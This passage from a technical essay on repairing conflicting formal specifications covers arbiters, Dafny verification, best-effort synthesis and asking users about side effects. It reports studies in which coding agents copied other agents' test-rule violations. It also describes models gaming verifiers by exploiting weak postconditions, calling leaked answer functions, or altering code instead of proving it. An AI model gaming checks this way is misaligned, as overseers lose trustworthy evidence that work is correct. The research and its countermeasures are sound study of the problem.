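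Two explanations fit these results. Agents may treat an accepted violation as permission, and they may also copy it because it shows a method that works. Changing only the label affected how many agents copied the code, which supports the first explanation. But many agents copied rejected code too, which fits the second, because the method was still visible.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a neighbour that had broken the rule also broke it, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced violations. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents broke the rule without a warning and 18 of 84 with one. But when the record already contained an accepted violation, 82% broke the rule despite a warning.

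The effect did not always persist. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted violation broke the rule again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When fresh agents took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% broke the rule. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Zhang's agents ignored reports of other agents' violations, while Vaid's agents often copied such violations. Zhang's messages described the violation without showing code and disclosed that the tests were contradictory. When Vaid added a note to the team record disclosing the test's fault, the share of GPT-4.1 agents that copied the violation fell from 86% to 44%, but the share for GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 95% to 81%.

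The models differed widely too. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see an accepted violation, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another experiment in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied violations far more often than GPT-5.5, so one good result does not show how a whole family of models behaves.

### Weakening what has to be proved

Formal verification replaces tests with a proof that covers every permitted input. A function's specification usually has a precondition, which must hold when other code calls the function, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. These resemble an assumption and a guarantee, respectively.

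Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, give the example of a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, where n and the result are both natural numbers. Its postcondition states that the result equals n(n + 1)/2. Weakening this condition lets much simpler programs pass:

| Postcondition | What the function may do |
|---|---|
| result = n(n + 1)/2 | It must return the correct sum |
| result ≥ n | It may return n |
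| result ≥ 0 | It may return any natural number, such as 0 |

The last condition is trivially true, because no natural number is below zero. The verifier would still report success.

Strengthening the precondition can have the same effect. If the precondition requires n to be 0, a function that always returns 0 satisfies even the original postcondition. If no input can meet the precondition, every program passes verification, just as a controller need not meet its guarantees when an assumption is false.

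A model can benefit from a weak postcondition that someone else wrote. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and used the verifier's result as the reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. These figures are not the share of programs that verified, because programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit.

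Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out tasks. In one, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the required answer, and the model called it. Both weaknesses came with the dataset, so the model had learned to satisfy specifications that already lacked the important requirement and had not dropped it itself.

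Five tasks are too few to show how common this was. Tan later had another model grade 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 it rated faithful enough to the original problem, free of leaked answers, and difficult. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the number removed doesn't show how many specifications were weak. On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and later fell to 9.7%. Tan considers the lower reward a more accurate measure of ability, although harder tasks would also lower it.

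A model can also change the program instead of proving it correct. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gave models finished Dafny programs and asked them to add only the annotations that the verifier needs for a proof. Models sometimes altered the code as well. In one example, a model changed a variable's value before a loop from a + 1 to a. A proof of the altered program would not establish that the original is correct.

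The verifier checks only that the program, specification and annotations are consistent with each other, so a model can make a failed check pass by changing any of them. Banerjee and colleagues therefore strip the annotations from the model's answer and reject the answer unless the remaining code is identical to the original. In later training, Tan penalised answers that changed the specification or bypassed the verifier.

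Comparing the answer with the original specification catches unauthorised changes, but it cannot detect that the original was too weak from the start. It also doesn't help when the model writes the specification itself, as in the *SWE-Proof* experiment described earlier, because there is no original to compare with. Someone then has to check what the specification excludes.

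## Checking a repair before it is used

An engineer who repairs a reactive specification can automate part of this check, because the dropped clause is still there to test against. A model checker is a program that examines every trace a controller can produce. If any of them breaks a given formula, it returns one as a counterexample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Model-check the new controller against the dropped clause.
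2. Collect input sequences on which the controller breaks it.
3. For each sequence, decide whether the breach was avoidable.
4. Narrow the repair to the unavoidable cases, synthesize a new controller and start again.

The first step always finds a breach, since no controller could satisfy the original specification. The engineer can stop when only unavoidable breaches remain.

### Four rounds on the arbiter

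Suppose the engineer has replaced the arbiter's G3 with mutual exclusion, and the tool has returned the controller that alternates grants and ignores its inputs. This controller breaks G3 on many input sequences. A model checker usually returns only one, so the engineer has to exclude each kind of breach after seeing it and run the check again. Three kinds might turn up:

| Requests | Resource | Outputs that would have satisfied every clause |
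|---|---|---|
| None | Never available | No grants |
| Process 1 at step 0 | Available from step 1 | g1 at step 1 |
| Process 1 at step 0 | Never available | None exist |

The engineer can fill in the last column by fixing the inputs and using a solver to check whether any outputs satisfy all the clauses, old and new. Because the solver has the whole input sequence, the test can count a violation as avoidable even when the controller would have had to know later inputs to avoid it. The result is fair in the second row, because G1 sets no deadline and the arbiter could have waited.

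The arbiter had to break a clause only at the third breach, and even there it could have kept G3 by leaving the request unanswered. So the engineer restores G3, keeps mutual exclusion, and weakens G1 and G2 instead.

In the second round, the engineer tries the relaxed response clauses that Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest, which let one process wait while the other is served. The tool may now return the controller that sets g2 equal to a and never grants g1. The clause to check is now G1, and the first counterexample may be harmless: process 1 makes a request and the resource never becomes available. To skip such cases, the engineer checks the controller against □(r1 ∧ ◇a → ◇g1) instead. The next counterexample is a real fault, in which process 2 gets every grant while process 1 waits forever. The engineer therefore limits process 2 to one turn:

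□(r1 → (¬a W (g1 ∨ (g2 ∧ ○(¬a W g1)))))

After a request from process 1, the arbiter must grant one of the two processes as soon as the resource is available. If it grants process 2, it must grant process 1 the next time the resource is available. A matching clause covers requests from process 2.

The third round finds a smaller fault. Process 1 requests the resource and process 2 never does, but the arbiter gives process 2 the only step in which the resource is available. The engineer adds the clauses from the first section that forbid unrequested grants.

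In the fourth round, G1 or G2 fails only if the resource never becomes available after a request, or becomes available only once while both processes are waiting. In the first case, no arbiter could have met the request without breaking G3. In the second, an arbiter can serve only one of the two processes. A different choice at an earlier step would sometimes have left only one process waiting, but the arbiter could not have known which process would ask again. The engineer can stop here. The specification is realizable because an arbiter can remember which process it passed over and serve that one next.

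### What the check misses

Model-checking a controller tests only that controller, and the next synthesis run may return a different one. To test the specification itself, the engineer can use a solver to find any trace that satisfies all the new clauses and contains an avoidable breach. If no such trace exists, no controller that satisfies the new clauses can produce an avoidable breach. A trace that the solver finds may still be harmless, because a controller that has to handle every input might never produce it.

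A learned policy is often too large to model-check. The engineer can instead apply the same test to breaches in recorded runs, but rare breaches may not appear in the recordings, and no finite recording can prove that a liveness clause has failed.

More fundamentally, the procedure can find only breaches of clauses that somebody wrote. If the engineer deletes P2 from the mine pump's specification, checking the new controller against P2 can reveal that the pump runs when methane is present, but not that it runs dry in clean air, because doing so breaks neither P1 nor P2.

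Narrowing a repair can even add a harm of this kind. The original G1 let the arbiter wait a few steps after the resource came back, but the narrowed clause forces it to grant at once. If the resource is a memory module that needs three steps to start up, the first write may be lost. No tool can find this gap without information about what the user intended, because no clause covers start-up.

### Certifying that a specification leaves a choice

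A tool can, however, show where a specification leaves behavior undetermined. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) do this for Dafny programs in *DafnyCert*. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows two or more for some input.

Their tool first tries to prove that the specification is strong. It writes a small program that calls the method twice with the same input, then uses the verifier to try to prove that the results are equal. The verifier may use only the method's specification, not its code, so a successful proof means that the specification allows only one output for each input. If the proof fails, the tool makes small changes to the method's code and looks for a version that still passes verification but gives a different output on some input. Such a version proves that the specification is weak, and anyone can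 check this by running it on that input.

One method is meant to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its postcondition requires only that the result not be negative. With one existing rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original code returns 462, while the tool's version returns 0, which also satisfies the postcondition.

The tool settled 3,570 of 3,910 methods (91.3%) automatically. Silva and colleagues settled four more by hand and used a language-model agent for the other 336, with a separate validator checking every certificate. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 strong.

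Weakness in a specification is a defect only when at least one of the permitted outputs is unacceptable, as 0 is for the ladder. If the task has a single correct answer, any second permitted output is wrong. The arbiter's final specification does not determine which process goes first when both make their first request together, but either order is fine. Requiring a single output would mean adding a clause that picks the order, and routinely adding such clauses could make the specification unrealizable again. A strong specification can also be defective, since it can require a single output that is wrong, as Silva and colleagues found in one case in their data.

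### How well people judge formal specifications

People have to decide which permitted behaviours are acceptable, and the usual advice is to have an expert approve each repair. Experiments cast doubt on whether reading the formulas is enough to judge a repair.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, the logic with numbers and time intervals described earlier. For each one, participants decided whether every plan that satisfied it would win. If not, they said whether no plan could satisfy it or whether some plan that satisfied it could lose. They received instructions and practice questions first, and were paid for correct answers.

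On average, participants judged 45% of the specifications correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid specifications, but more often than not they also approved specifications that permitted losing plans. This error matters most for a repair, because the approved specification has a loophole.

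Rewriting the formulas as indented English text or as decision trees made no significant difference. Participants were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and they too tended to be overconfident. Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods, and none had written the specifications or worked with the system, so an engineer might judge a familiar specification better than they did.

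Specialists also make mistakes with LTL. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) ran three rounds of questions with students in a university logic course (90, 57 and 11 people) and one with 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Both groups made similar errors in all three tasks, and most errors came from writing formulas. The project began after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing LTL and neither he nor the audience noticed. Kress-Gazit and Torfah, who know the subject well, made the same kind of mistake when they suggested writing □(r1 ↔ ◇g1), which rules out every arbiter.

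In a newer comparison, human annotators had labelled 218 of the Dafny specifications by whether they captured the intended behaviour. Of the 51 that turned out to be weak, the annotators had labelled 19 as strong. Some of those labels may be defensible if the task allowed several answers. Language models did worse on another benchmark. In files containing a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak.

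Meaningful names may help less than hoped. An earlier study, summarised by Siu and colleagues, found that trained computer scientists reasoned less strictly when a formula referred to things in the real world. An expert needs to know that b means methane to see which clause matters more, but may then read the clause as it should be written rather than as it is.

Expert approval is still necessary, since nobody else can say whether a flood is better than an explosion. But it is a poor safeguard if the expert sees only a formula. It would be better to show the expert the counterexamples and ask, for example, "Process 1 asked at step 0, the resource was free, and process 2 got it every time. Is that acceptable?" The expert can answer this without knowing formal logic. These studies did not test whether people judge repairs better this way, and plain English did not help in the capture-the-flag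 experiment, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

### Asking which side effects are acceptable

A robot can ask its user such questions before it acts. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has to turn off a switch. Every route to the switch changes something else, for example by dirtying a carpet or moving a box. The robot knows that it may change some features of the world, called free, and must not change others, called locked. The rest are unknown, and it must treat them as locked until the user frees them. At the start, no route satisfies these constraints.

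Suppose there are two routes. Both cross carpet 1, after which one crosses carpet 2 and the other carpet 3. The robot can stop asking in two situations:

- It has found a safe route, because every carpet on that route is free.
- It has proved that no safe route exists, because each route crosses at least one locked carpet.

The robot cannot reach the switch if carpet 1 is locked or if carpets 2 and 3 are both locked, so the blocking sets {1} and {2, 3} correspond to unrealizable cores. The carpets on each route, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, correspond to correction sets. A repair algorithm would delete the constraints in one of these correction sets, but this robot may ignore a constraint only with the user's permission.

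The order of the questions affects how many are needed. Suppose carpet 1 is free with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.6. Asking about carpet 1 first takes fewer questions, 1.7 on average, because a "no" ends the search at once. The more obvious approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the carpet on it most likely to be free, which here is carpet 2 or 3. This takes 2.24 questions on average.

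Zhang and colleagues score each feature by how much progress an answer should bring towards either ending:

score = P(free) × (share of blocking sets that contain it) + P(locked) × (share of routes that change it)

Carpet 1 scores 0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Carpets 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 × ½ = 0.5, so the robot asks about carpet 1. A second version of the method estimates how many questions would remain after each answer, which takes slightly longer to compute.

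In simulations on a 6-by-6 grid with up to 14 carpets, both versions of the heuristic needed close to the smallest possible number of questions, and the second came closer. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, while both versions took far less. In a larger grid with 40 carpets, where the exact optimum was infeasible to compute, the second version again did best.

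*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, covers the easier case in which the robot already has a safe route. The robot may then ask one question about a few features to find a better route, and it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret.

Both methods depend on someone supplying a list of features. A robot whose model includes carpets and boxes but not the cat will never ask the user whether it is acceptable to let the cat out. The researchers also assume that the user's answers about different features are independent, so the robot cannot learn that one dirty carpet is tolerable but two are not. The experiments used simulated users, so they did not measure how reliably people answer.

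### Doing as well as possible under the original specification

Another option is to keep every clause and accept a controller that sometimes fails. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin proposed best-effort synthesis for this purpose. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) defines a strategy as best-effort if no other strategy strictly dominates it. One strategy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment behaviour that the other can handle, and against at least one more.

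The best-effort condition is weaker than the remorsefree condition discussed earlier, which requires a strategy to do at least as well as every other on every input sequence. A best-effort strategy always exists, even when no remorsefree one does. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by construction. The proof starts from any strategy and finds a history after which that strategy does worse than it could. It replaces the strategy from that point on with one that does as well as possible, then moves to the next such history. The limit of this process is a best-effort strategy.

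For the two cars driving side by side, keeping speed succeeds in some futures and accelerating succeeds in others. Neither choice dominates the other, so both count as best-effort. When a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that if a goal is unenforceable at first but the environment's behaviour later makes it enforceable, a best-effort strategy will enforce it. Best-effort synthesis has the same worst-case complexity as ordinary synthesis.

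These papers use LTLf, a version of LTL for tasks that end, but the idea also applies to the arbiter. The arbiter cannot force success, because the environment can withhold the resource, but success remains possible as long as the arbiter has not broken G3. Granting an unavailable resource would make success impossible, so a best-effort arbiter never does it. It keeps G3 without anyone having to choose a clause to drop.

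A best-effort arbiter may still be slow. An arbiter that grants only at every thousandth available step is also best-effort, because at every point there is some future in which it answers every request.

The mine pump example shows a worse problem, which also affects the remorsefree condition. Once high water and methane have occurred together, the specification can no longer be satisfied, so a best-effort controller may do anything afterwards, including running the pump in methane indefinitely. The engineer would need to give the controller a fallback, such as a priority order or the methane exception.

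Because a best-effort strategy always exists, the tool can return one without reporting a conflict. An engineer should therefore run the ordinary realizability check first to find out whether the controller is guaranteed to succeed or is only best-effort.

### Giving the system a new skill

A conflict sometimes arises because the system lacks a capability, rather than because the specification is too demanding. In the mine, a second, spark-free pump driven by compressed air would let the controller remove water when methane is present without breaking P2. The engineer would still rewrite P1 so that either pump counts, but the mine would stay dry and safe.

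*Contract-Based Specification Refinement and Repair for Mission Planning* (Mallozzi, Incer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two responses when a library of ready-made robot behaviours cannot carry out a mission. The designer can keep the specification and search other libraries for the missing part, or change the specification to fit the library.

*INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds skills after an assumption fails during operation. In one example, a robot carries a cup between two tables and must not bring an empty cup into one area. The specification assumes that the cup's status changes only while it stands on a table. This assumption fails when the cup becomes empty in the robot's hand on the way to that area, and the robot has no skill for turning back.

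A language model receives a plain-English description of the workspace, the robot's current behaviour and the failed assumption, and proposes new skills. Each skill specifies where the robot must be before, during and after it. The software adds the skills to the specification, relaxes the failed assumption to allow what happened, and runs a realizability check. If the check fails, the software turns the counterstrategy into a short explanation of the problem, such as the safety clause a skill would break, and the model tries again, up to five times.

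The researchers tested 12 failures with three runs each, using OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024:

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full method | 97% |
| Without feedback from failed checks | 72% |
| Without the plain-English descriptions | 56% |

An earlier method without a language model took about 144 seconds on the smallest workspace, compared with 92 for the new method. The earlier method never finished within the 50-minute limit on the three larger workspaces.

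The realizability check makes it safe to take suggestions from an unreliable source, because a skill that doesn't resolve the conflict fails the check. But the check covers only the skill's description. Engineers still have to make sure that the robot can perform the skill, and that the skill causes no damage that the specification fails to rule out. A new skill gives the controller new outputs, which the old clauses weren't written to cover.

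### Keeping a log, or building nothing

If the engineer does weaken a clause, a written record lets others review the decision later. For the arbiter, it could contain:

- the original G1 and G2 and the clauses that replaced them;
- the counterstrategy that forced the change, in which process 1 makes a request and the resource never becomes available;
- the two kinds of breach that remain, and who accepted them;
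- what would justify restoring the original clauses, such as a promise from the resource's operator that it will always come back.

A log matters most when the system repairs itself during operation, since nobody may be watching. The published accounts of the Seaquest repair differ on whether it weakened any rescue goals. A log of the old and new clauses would settle this. A monitor can also record how often each exception applies. If the engineer accepted the methane exception expecting high water and methane to coincide once a year, but they coincide every week, someone should review the repair.

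The engineer can also report the conflict and build nothing. For example, when the querying robot has proved that no safe route exists, it stops and tells the user that it cannot reach the switch safely. This is the right outcome when every available repair permits something unacceptable and the task can wait. Turning off a switch can usually wait another hour, but a mine without a pump controller may flood. Building nothing in that case in effect drops P1 in every situation, unless a person takes over the pump.
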